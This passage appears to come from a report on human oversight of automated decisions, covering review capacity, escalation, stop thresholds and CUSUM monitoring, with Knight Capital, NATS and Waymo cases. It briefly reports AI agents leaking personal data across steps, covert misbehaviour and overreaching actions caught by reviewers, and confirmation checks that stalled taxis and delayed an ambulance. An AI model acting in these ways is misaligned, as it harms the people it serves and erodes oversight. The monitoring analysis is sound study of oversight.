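In the water-damage example, the team leader spent an hour collecting a larger sample while the faulty system went on refusing claims. The extra errors in that hour cost €8,400. If the team leader had held the water-damage decisions at ten o'clock, reviewers could have drawn the same sample from the held decisions just as quickly.

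An hour's hold on one claim type costs about €300 in delay, including the time to clear the backlog. That is much cheaper than watching a real fault for an hour, even though a hold seems more drastic. How likely a fault must be to justify each step depends on these costs. If three flags arrived on most days for harmless reasons, the cost of the holds would add up, and the office should raise that trigger.

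So the office should let a team leader place a hold while the evidence comes in, although the table reserves step 5 for the manager. After an hour, the manager would have to confirm or release the hold. The claims should stay on hold until then, even if the manager is in a meeting.

Lower steps can also become an excuse for delay. A manager who has raised the sampling rate has done something visible and may feel able to keep waiting for more reports. A time limit on each step would help. If the larger sample hasn't settled the question within an hour, the office should move to the next step unless somebody writes down why it should not. Whoever wants to wait then has to justify it, whereas usually a person has to argue for stopping.

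### When nobody answers

An escalation ladder that depends on people has to allow for times when they are unavailable. For single actions, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit on every approval request, because an agent can otherwise stall indefinitely. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or to management, or the system should fall back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

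The claims office faces the opposite danger at most of its steps, because an unanswered warning leaves the system running. Suppose the larger sample shows a serious fault in water-damage claims. The team leader has ten minutes to respond, and then a deputy has another ten. If neither does, an automatic cut-off holds all water-damage decisions. During those 20 minutes, the system decides 100 more claims and makes about 14 more errors than usual, which cost €2,800.

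However, blocking isn't always the safe default, because an unanswered message could then stop people's benefits. An organisation should decide in advance what happens to each kind of decision when nobody answers.

The clock should stop only when somebody makes a decision, because many people will press "acknowledge" to silence an alarm and then forget about it. The manager should have to choose between releasing the claims, keeping the present step and moving up to the next one. Rejecting an escalation is also legitimate. In Kim and colleagues' system, a higher tier can return a case to the lower one but must include feedback. In the office, a team leader who gets a reason with each rejection is more likely to raise the next problem.

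### Gradual drift

A ladder works best for sudden faults. If a system gets slightly worse each month, each day looks much like the last, so no single decision justifies moving up a step. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes how this can happen to AI agents even when nobody retrains the model. An agent's earlier work accumulates in its memory and influences its later work, so small changes can reinforce themselves. An office that checks its system only after software updates would miss this gradual decline.

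Suppose the claims office's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.3 percentage points a month. A manager who compares each month's random sample with the previous one will see a small difference that chance could easily produce. After six months the rate would be 2.8%, and the office would be making 336 wrong decisions a day instead of 120.

The solution is to compare each month with a fixed baseline, such as the error rate when the office last tested the system thoroughly. The second month's 1.6% would then probably stand out, because it is above the usual range for a sound system. The office will sometimes have good reason to change the baseline, such as when it starts insuring a new kind of building. But a person should have to approve the change, because a baseline that updates automatically will drift along with the system.

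Drift can also happen within a single task. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails a summary to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the email includes the customers' personal data. A program that checked each action separately would probably approve all of them.

Dhodapkar and Pishori track three things as an agent works: the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. They combine these into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". From recorded tasks, they estimate the chance of moving from each level to every other in one step and put these chances in a table, **P**. Multiplying the table by itself *h* times gives the chance that an agent now at level *i* will commit a violation within *h* steps:

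P(violation within *h* steps) = [**P**ʰ] at row *i*, column "violated"

Across all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step and a 46% chance within five steps. In research and communication tasks, the five-step chance at that level is 85%, but in system administration and debugging the chance stays below 5% at every level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each kind of task. When the predicted chance gets too high, it intervenes and can block the action, warn the agent or wait for a person.

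The study used 357 recorded runs of 40 simulated office and programming tasks, and kept 72 for the test. The monitor detected 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs (4 of 34). An AI model that judged each step separately detected only 52.6% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe ones. When that model could also see the three latest actions, it detected 57.9% but raised false alarms on 47.1%.

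These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task almost always predicted whether a run would end in a violation. All 100 research and communication runs did, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. Without any tracking, a rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations in the full set with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the monitor also can't inspect the content of what an agent sends, so it counts an email as a violation even if the agent has removed the personal data.

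The study still gives a good reason to set triggers separately for each kind of work. An alarm that suits communication tasks would constantly interrupt system administrators, while one that suits administrators would miss most leaks. But when nearly every run of a task ends in the same violation, an approval gate on the final email is more useful than predicting the violation a few steps ahead.

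## What review and stopping cost in throughput

Review and stopping both reduce throughput, the number of decisions an organisation completes in a given time. Review reduces it slightly every day, even when the system works well, while a stop reduces it sharply but only on the few days it is used. Extra reviewers can shorten the daily queue, and spare processing capacity can speed up recovery from a stop.

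### Why reviewers need spare time

The claims office receives 720 claims a day, the most its 12 reviewers can read. If one reviewer were ill for a day, 60 claims would go unread, and the team would never have the spare time to catch up.

Utilisation is the work that arrives divided by the work the team can do. It is 100% with 12 reviewers and 80% with 15. Queues form well below 100% utilisation because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer with nothing to read at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at three, and busier reviewers have less free time to catch up.

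Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait before somebody starts on a case:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c measures how much the time per case varies (its standard deviation divided by its average). Suppose only one reviewer in the office can judge subsidence claims, which take ten minutes on average, with c = 1. The average wait is 10 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and over three hours at 95%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

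A team that shares one queue does much better, because a claim can go to whoever is free. The standard model for such a team, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also uses, gives these waits for the office's 72 claims an hour:

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |
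| 13 | 92% | 7 minutes |
| 14 | 86% | 2.4 minutes |
| 15 | 80% | 1 minute |

Fifteen reviewers are therefore a sensible number. At the same load, reviewing all 12,000 claims would take 250. (A team that large could keep waits short with about 210, but it would have little room for illness.)

Under Little's law, the average number of cases in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. With 15 reviewers, a claim spends about 11 minutes in review, including the wait, so about 13 claims are there at any time. If the average were 144 at the same arrival rate, each claim would be spending two hours there. The law holds for almost any queue that isn't steadily growing, so the office can estimate delays by counting files.

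The waiting formula also shows how a tool that saves time can lengthen a queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and makes more work later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The AI drafts shorten the wait only if people working by hand would be busy more than about 76% of the time. A claims office has the same problem when missed errors come back to its reviewers as complaints.

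### When reviewers fall behind

Tiredness is one reason why busy reviewers check less, but Bartolucci and Vivo derive the same behaviour for reviewers who never tire. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to limit the total cost reads a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay to other cases, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. In one of their simulated examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers skip more of the doubtful drafts just when there are more of them.

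The best measurements of overloaded review come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, output and the load on each reviewer had both nearly doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

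With the lighter review, engineers did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of the changes afterwards. This is evidence against assuming that less human review always means more errors, although these counts would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet. In another study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in only 16%.

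*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes how long identity checks took for an American credit product before and after the company introduced AI agents. Before, the median case took two to three days. Afterwards, about four in five cases finished the same day, while the others went to human reviewers and took up to a week. Some of those applicants probably waited longer than they would have before, but the reported median and maximum don't show how many.

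How much review an office needs depends partly on the system it buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. In the claims office, a gap of that size would mean reviewing 1,152 more claims a day, which would take 24 more reviewers at 80% load.

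Growth then uses up any spare capacity. If claims grew by 30% a year and the office kept sending 6% of them to reviewers, its 15 reviewers would reach full load in about ten months. Naito calculates that at this growth rate, doubling a team's capacity delays full load by only 2.6 years, and recommends limiting how fast the work grows. Naito is mainly concerned with institutions where anyone can submit. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. An insurer has some protection because only its customers can claim.

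### The backlog after a stop

A two-hour full stop affects claimants for much longer than two hours. It leaves the claims office with 2,400 held decisions, which take eight hours to clear with spare capacity of 300 an hour.

The backlog therefore rises to 2,400 and falls back to zero over ten hours, averaging 1,200. The total delay is 12,000 decision-hours, which cost €12,000. If the office decides claims in order of arrival, people who claim during those ten hours wait an hour on average, by Little's law, although four-fifths of them claim after the system is running again.

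Holding a quarter of the claims costs only a tenth as much as holding them all. If the manager holds one of four equal claim types for two hours, 600 decisions accumulate. The office can use all its spare capacity on them and clears them in two hours, so the delay costs €1,200.

The length of a stop matters even more, because a longer stop creates a larger backlog that also takes longer to clear. Doubling the length of a full stop quadruples the cost, from €3,000 for one hour to €12,000 for two and €48,000 for four.

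The €12,000 also depends on having 300 claims an hour of spare capacity.

| Spare capacity per hour | Time to clear 2,400 decisions | Cost of a two-hour full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4 hours | €7,200 |
| 300 | 8 hours | €12,000 |
| 100 | 24 hours | €31,200 |
| 50 | 48 hours | €60,000 |
| 0 | Never | €2,400 for every further hour |

An office that runs its computers close to full load to save money is therefore making its brake more expensive to use.

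The reviewers can also become the bottleneck. While the office clears the backlog at 1,500 decisions an hour, the usual 6% comes to 90 claims an hour, the most that 15 reviewers can read. The manager would be wise to double the random sample after the restart, but the system would then have to slow to about 1,290 decisions an hour. The backlog would take 28 hours to clear instead of eight, and the stop would cost €36,000. Borrowing a few trained clerks for the day would be much cheaper.

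### What real halts have cost

On 28 August 2023, the program that processes Britain's flight plans failed to distinguish between two places with the same three-letter code, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. It calculated that an aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid passing bad data to air traffic controllers. The backup program received the same plan and did the same, and both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

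Staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour, while the program typically handled 800 in a busy hour. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people and cost between £75 million and £100 million. The cut-off was automatic, but a halt ordered by a person would have cost as much if it had removed the same capacity.

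The operator estimated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could replace 80% of the program's capacity, but it expected more typing errors. The review panel agreed that this was not worth the money. Even if the extra staff had prevented the whole loss, the savings would have covered their cost only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years.

During an October 2025 halt at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the backlog did more damage than the original fault. Engineers repaired the fault, which was in a database's address records, in under three hours, but full recovery took nearly 12 hours more. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one internal system then had to renew its connections to so many servers that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by restricting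 new work and restarting parts of the system.

The claims office's calculation leaves out this kind of extra work, so it may be too optimistic. For instance, if a builder's quote expires while a claim is waiting, the claimant has to get another one and somebody has to assess the claim again. Published costs for halting an automated claims or benefits system are hard to find, and airline delay costs are a poor substitute, so the office's €1 an hour remains an assumption.

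### Three designs over a year

The office could have people review everything, review 6% of claims and keep a brake, or rely on the brake alone. Comparing these needs some further illustrative assumptions:

- A reviewer costs €240 a day, so at 80% load each claim costs €5 to read.
- Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the claims they read. The riskiest 5% of claims contain half of all errors.
- One serious fault a year gets past testing and the automatic limits, which all three designs keep.
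- With reviewers' samples to go on, the manager orders a two-hour full stop after three hours. Without them, the manager has to wait for complaints and takes three working days, or 30 hours.
- The brake works nine times in ten. A fault that nobody stops runs for ten working days.

| Yearly cost, € million | Review everything, no brake | Review 6%, with a brake | Brake alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 21.90 | 1.31 | 0 |
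| Ordinary errors that get through | 1.75 | 5.20 | 8.76 |
| Delay from review | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Serious fault, including any stop | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| **Total** | **25.05** | **7.00** | **10.01** |

Reviewing some claims and also having a brake is clearly the cheapest option. Reading one of the riskiest claims costs €5 and prevents €16 of errors on average. Reading any other claim also costs €5 but prevents only about 84 cents of errors. The brake is worth having too, because it cuts the cost of the yearly fault in the middle design from €3.36 million to €0.44 million.

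The brake alone does worse partly because it can't respond to ordinary errors and partly because the manager no longer has the samples that would reveal a fault quickly. If the office also dropped its testing and automatic limits, it would have 20 serious faults a year, and relying on the brake would cost about €34 million.

The ranking depends most on the cost of a wrong decision. Below about €62, the brake alone is the cheapest design, because review costs more than the errors it would prevent. Reviewing everything is cheapest if a wrong decision costs more than about €1,330, or if the system's ordinary error rate rises above about 6%, although an office with an error rate that high should probably repair or replace the system.

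Cheaper reviewers would also change the result, but only if they cost less than about €30 a day, and no human reviewer in Europe costs that little. A second AI system might, which may be why automated review spread so quickly at the company He and colleagues studied. But the second system would have to fail independently of the first.

Some of the assumptions favour universal review. If 250 reviewers with little to find caught only 60% of errors, about the share of overreaching actions that people blocked in Yan's experiment, universal review would be worth its cost only if a wrong decision cost at least about €5,500. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which people who reviewed selected cases detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than under blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate. That is only one comparison, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.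 Adding a brake to the universal design would save at most €0.67 million, and cutting its team to 210 would save €3.5 million. Neither saving is large enough to change the ranking of the designs.

### When delay does the harm

Waiting can do more harm than the calculations above suggest. They assume that an hour's delay costs €1 and an error costs €200, but in San Francisco, waiting for a human check blocked an ambulance.

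On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the operators fell behind. More than 1,500 taxis stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

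KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a city hearing the following March, reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If 1,500 vehicles asked for help at once and each answer took two minutes, 70 operators would need about 43 minutes to answer them all. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of the checks may have been unnecessary.

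In the office's yearly comparison, partial review with a brake remains the cheapest option even if the cost of delay rises a long way, up to about €64 per claim per hour. That figure is an average, and an hour's delay harms some claimants far more than others. The harm can also rise suddenly, since a week's wait may mean a missed rent payment, which is much worse than 168 separate one-hour delays. The office should therefore review urgent claims first on ordinary days too, and someone needs the authority to release one during a stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about approval gates, which can become unsafe if they allow no exceptions when delay is the greater danger.

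### Harms without a price

Some harms shouldn't be priced and weighed against saved time. Suppose a fault makes the system refuse valid claims from people who write in a second language. If each error is priced at €200, 100 of these refusals count the same as 100 small overpayments. Most people would say the refusals are worse, because the office has treated a group of its customers unfairly. Raising the price to €2,000 would give the refusals more weight, but it would still imply that enough saved time could make up for them.

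The office can instead decide that a person must read certain refusals regardless of the calculation's result. If 2% of claims could leave somebody without a home, reading those 240 a day would take five reviewers and cost €438,000 a year. The people responsible for the office can use that figure to decide whether to adopt the rule.

Defenders of pricing reasonably reply that if the office can't hire anyone else, those five reviewers have to stop reading other claims, some of which also contain serious errors. The office then has to choose between the harms even if it refuses to compare them. This is a good reason to compare the protected claims with one another and with the claims that lose their reviewers, but it doesn't show that an unfair refusal and an hour's wait have a common price.

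### Rare disasters

The middle design's €0.44 million for serious faults is an average of two outcomes. The fault and the stop together cost about €113,000 if the brake works and €3.36 million if it fails. The second figure assumes someone ends the fault after ten days, but Robodebt lasted for years. A fault that ran for a year would cost the office €123 million, which would raise the middle design's overall average cost from €7 million to about €19 million.

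Averages can make a disaster look small. Britain's flight-plan program had processed over 15 million plans before this fault occurred. Spread over those plans, the loss is only £5 to £7 per plan. The office should therefore also ask what its worst plausible year would cost and whether it could survive it. Naito adds that where errors are severe, people care about the number of serious failures, which can rise with volume even while the error rate falls.

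The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. The Civil Aviation Authority's review put the airlines' costs at about £65 million, and many passengers lost holidays or wages that nobody repaid, but the operator of the flight-plan system expected a penalty of about £1.8 million. If the claims office counted only its own losses, it could leave out most of the harm from a wrong refusal and nearly all the harm from delay.

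## When the evidence justifies a stop

Whoever holds the brake has to decide whether to use it before knowing if the fault is real. If the manager of the illustrative claims office waits for certainty, wrong decisions accumulate, but stopping at every odd result would needlessly delay thousands of sound claims.

### The break-even probability

A stop costs about the same whether or not anything is wrong, but it averts harm only if there is a fault. So stopping is worthwhile when

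p × H > C

where p is the probability of a fault, H is the harm the stop would avert if the fault is real, and C is the cost of stopping. The break-even probability is therefore C ÷ H.

In the claims office, a two-hour full stop during a serious fault prevents 336 extra wrong decisions, which saves €67,200 at the illustrative figures. The delay, including the time to clear the backlog, costs €12,000, or about 18% of that saving. The manager should therefore order the stop once the probability of a serious fault exceeds about 18%.

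Stopping the system can be worthwhile even when a fault is unlikely. Suppose the manager faces 100 mornings like this, each with a 20% chance of a fault. Stopping every time costs €1.2 million. It achieves nothing on 80 of those mornings, but averts €1.34 million of errors on the other 20. The break-even point would be 50% only if the two mistakes cost the same. Here, stopping a sound system wastes €12,000, while letting a faulty one run loses €55,200 (the €67,200 of errors minus the €12,000 that a stop would have cost), which is 4.6 times as much.

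*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) gives the general formula. If wrongly acting does 1 unit of harm and wrongly failing to act does β units, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + β). A β of 4.6 gives the manager's 18%. The threshold is above 50% when wrongly acting is the worse error. The paper is about donated kidneys, and its main results treat wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal allocation sequence as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out. β is then 0.5, so the system should keep the kidney in sequence only if the probability that this is the right choice is at least two-thirds.

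The threshold also depends on how much the manager stops and for how long.

| Illustrative stop | Cost | Harm averted if the fault is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 15 minutes | €188 | €8,400 | 2% |
| Everything, 1 hour | €3,000 | €33,600 | 9% |
| Everything, 2 hours | €12,000 | €67,200 | 18% |
| Everything, 4 hours | €48,000 | €134,400 | 36% |
| One claim type, 2 hours, when it contains the whole fault | €1,200 | €67,200 | 2% |
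| One claim type, 2 hours, when 15% of its decisions are wrong | €1,200 | €16,800 | 7% |

The 2% threshold for a single claim type assumes that all the extra errors come from that type, which would make more than half of its decisions wrong. For the milder water-damage fault, the threshold is 7%. Both are far below the 18% threshold for halting the office, so a manager who has a good idea which claim type is at fault should hold that type long before halting the office.

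For a full stop, the break-even probability rises by about nine percentage points per hour, because the cost of delay grows faster than the harm averted. It therefore makes sense to start with a short stop and review the held decisions before deciding whether to continue. This works less well if every restart has a fixed cost. If restarting took €1,000 of staff time, the break-even probability for a 15-minute stop would rise from 2% to 14%.

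All of this requires estimating p, which people can misjudge in either direction. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which derives a similar rule for passing single decisions to a person, proves that overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the average cost. A manager who always puts the chance of a fault ten points too low would not call a stop until the true chance was 28%.

### False stops and late stops

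A false stop is a halt ordered when the process was sound, and a late stop is one ordered after avoidable harm has been done. If a manager ordered every stop when the chance that the process was unsound was exactly 18%, 82 of every 100 stops would be false. A false stop is therefore poor evidence that somebody made a bad decision.

Late stops are harder to notice than false ones because everyone is relieved when the manager finally acts. But a serious fault costs the example office €560 a minute, so stopping 21 minutes late costs as much as a two-hour false stop. If the directors complain about false stops but never measure delays, the manager will learn to wait. After every stop, the office should work out when the evidence first passed the break-even point and record the delay.

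An alarm can be accurate and still not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this with simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run at many points and replayed it from there, sometimes letting the robot continue and sometimes trying a recovery movement. They calculated separately what stopping and starting again would cost. Their break-even false-alarm rate for stopping amounts to

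(failed runs ÷ successful runs) × (saving per failed run ÷ cost of a false alarm)

In the main tests, 11% to 14% of runs failed. A failed run only wasted time until it reached its limit of 220 steps, while a reset took as much time as ten typical successful runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

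Real detectors did much worse. One sounded an alarm in 88% of one robot system's failed runs, but on average only at step 133, when most of the time was gone. Its alarms were worth acting on only if no more than 1% of successful runs set off a false one. The actual rate was 7%, so it would have been better never to intervene. The usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none reliably beat doing nothing in the main tests. Where failures were more common, one detector sometimes did. These were simulations with assumed losses, and every failure was a run that timed out, so the percentages don't carry over to an office, but the formula does. With one serious fault a year, stopping is worthwhile for the claims office if it makes no more than about 4.6 false two-hour stops for each fault it stops promptly.

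### Why an alarm about a rare fault is weak

One demand a year on the brake means one in 3,650 operating hours, so the odds that a serious fault has begun in any given hour are 1 to 3,649. New evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a fault than if there isn't. To raise the chance of a fault to 18%, the manager needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 790.

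The office's random sample contains 12 claims an hour. A sound system gets 1% of decisions wrong and a faulty one 15%, so the likelihood ratio for k errors among the 12 is

(0.15 ÷ 0.01)ᵏ × (0.85 ÷ 0.99)¹²⁻ᵏ

| Errors among 12 claims | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a fault has begun | Faulty hours with at least this many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.08% | 86% |
| 2 | 49 | 1.3% | 56% |
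| 3 | 860 | 19% | 26% |
| 4 | 15,000 | 80% | 9% |

If two errors occur in an hour, the system is almost certainly sound, even though the usual number is zero and two errors are 49 times likelier if there is a fault. This is because there are so many sound hours in which two errors can occur by chance. The office would see two or more errors in an hour about 22 times a year without any fault. Three errors are just enough to justify a full stop, but only about a quarter of faulty hours produce that many. If there were a fault, a manager who waited for such an hour would wait 3.8 hours on average.

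Frequent checking adds to the problem because every check is another chance of a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts making things up, calculates that keeping false alarms below one in 100 texts of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) requires a rate near one in 10,000 per token. Likewise, an hourly test that is wrong only 1% of the time would give the claims office 36 false alarms a year.

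The starting odds also vary from hour to hour. Suppose the office updates its software monthly, and half of all serious faults begin within ten operating hours of an update. Two errors in those hours imply a 17% chance of a fault, nearly enough for a full stop, compared with less than 1% at any other time. A manager who has just installed an update should therefore be much quicker to stop.

### Adding the evidence up

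Judging each hour separately throws information away. Two errors at ten o'clock and two more at eleven should worry the manager more than either pair alone. A cumulative-sum test, which statisticians call CUSUM, keeps a running score instead. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the standard version for outcomes that are either good or bad:

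new score = max(0, old score + w)

The weight w is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under a fault to its probability without one. It is positive for a bad outcome and negative for a good one. For the office, w is +2.71 for an error and −0.15 for a correct decision. Counting 18 points up for an error and one point down for a correct decision is easier and keeps nearly the same ratio.

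The score never falls below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that this lets the test detect a decline quickly even after a run of good results. With an ordinary running total, three excellent months could offset a bad week, so the test could miss it.

If the office sets the cumulative test's alarm at 54 points, three errors in a row will trigger it, as will a longer run in which errors come too often. A serious fault triggers the alarm after about 30 sampled claims on average, or 2.5 hours, compared with 3.8 hours under the rule of three errors in one hour. The cumulative test also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 19 months instead of one every 16. Finding the yearly fault 1.3 hours earlier saves about €43,000 without adding any claims to read.

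Doctors have used the test for outcomes rarer than the office's errors. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied it to a year of births at a hospital in Bristol, looking for newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth. The usual rate was 0.44%. For first-time mothers, the test raised an alarm after the 755th birth, when there had been seven such babies, and again after the 1,387th. There were 27 cases among all the births studied, ten more than expected. The study used old records, so it can't show whether an earlier warning would have prevented any of them.

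A higher alarm limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. With Sibanda and Sibanda's limit, the test would on average detect a 50% rise in the odds among first-time mothers after 710 births and give a false alarm every 1,730 births. Raising the limit by half would increase the average interval between false alarms to 4,420 births and the detection delay to 1,300. The average interval can also make a false alarm seem less likely than it is. At the claims office it is 19 months, but the chance of at least one false alarm in any year is still 47%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes stricter standards that limit the chance of a false alarm over a set period, or over the whole time the monitor runs.

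A larger sample also helps. If the office read 60 random claims an hour, six errors would justify a full stop, and 90% of faulty hours would produce at least six. But the extra reading would cost about €876,000 a year, far more than the office could save by finding one fault a year a few hours sooner.

Enlarging the sample only after a warning is much cheaper. Suppose two errors turn up in an hour, and 15 reviewers put other work aside to read 30 more random claims. This takes 20 minutes and costs €150. If there is a fault, they have an 85% chance of finding at least three more errors, which would raise the probability of a fault above 40%. If the system is sound, the chance of finding three or more is about one in 300. Waiting 20 minutes would cost €11,200 if there were a fault, but at a probability of 1.3% the expected cost is only about €150. If the probability were already 50%, the expected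 cost would be €5,600, and the wait would not be worthwhile.

### How fast people can react

The harm during a fault depends on how long people take to notice it, decide what to do and carry out the stop.

| Illustrative stage | Time | Extra cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The cumulative score reaches its limit | 150 minutes | €84,000 |
| The manager checks the evidence and decides | 20 minutes | €11,200 |
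| Staff halt the system | 5 minutes | €2,800 |

Most of the loss occurs before anyone notices the fault, so a faster stop button would achieve little here. Automatic monitoring can detect a fault sooner because it can count every decision. If the system normally refuses 20% of claims and a fault raises this to 34%, refusals in ten minutes would rise from about 40 to 68, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the office uses its brake for faults that its automatic limits have missed, and people still have to read claims to find those.

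A program could also halt the office as soon as the cumulative score reached its limit, and the manager could then confirm or release the halt. A false halt that took the manager 15 minutes to release would cost about €190. If the fault were real, halting early would save €8,400 over the same 15 minutes. For an office that can restart easily, it is better to let the program act first and have a person make the lasting decision.

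An automatic cut-off is necessary when, even with the fastest realistic human response, a fault would do more harm than the organisation can accept. It also requires a metric that changes when the fault occurs, and halting must be safe even when the alarm is false. A payment system can usually halt safely for a few minutes. A fleet of driverless taxis can't if the cars stop in the middle of junctions, so its automatic response should be milder, such as taking no new passengers.

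### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its trading system acted faster than its staff could work out what was wrong. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, staff moved the part of the code that signalled when an order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg again.

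| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Staff install the new software in stages. A technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody checks |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending emails that report an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 a.m. | It has sent 97 of them. Nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The old code on the eighth server sends orders without stopping, and senior staff see a large position building up |
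| The next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new software from the seven good servers, which makes those servers run the old code too |

The system made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

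Each email was weak evidence on its own. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind. But before the market opened, even a small chance of a serious fault justified having a technician look at one, which would have taken almost no effort.

After 9:30 the evidence was strong, but staff had trouble using it. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, and at their average pace the trades would have exceeded it in about a second. The limit wasn't connected to the trading system. The monitoring screen did not display limits or sound alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from. An automatic cut-off at $2 million might have stopped trading too often on ordinary days, but one at $200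 million would still have stopped these trades within about a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies.

Knight's technicians also tried to repair the system while it ran. They went back to earlier software, which is often a reasonable remedy and worked in the water-damage example, but here the earlier software contained the fault. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong guess about the cause would have lost them some time but no money in the market. The SEC concluded that Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned, and that its technicians needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

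### Rules written in advance or judgment on the day

The lesson from Knight is to write the threshold down beforehand. During a fault, people are busy and afraid of making an expensive mistake, so they may easily ask for ten more minutes. A written rule lets them weigh the costs calmly before a fault occurs. It also protects the manager, because a false stop that followed the rule is the office's decision as much as the manager's.

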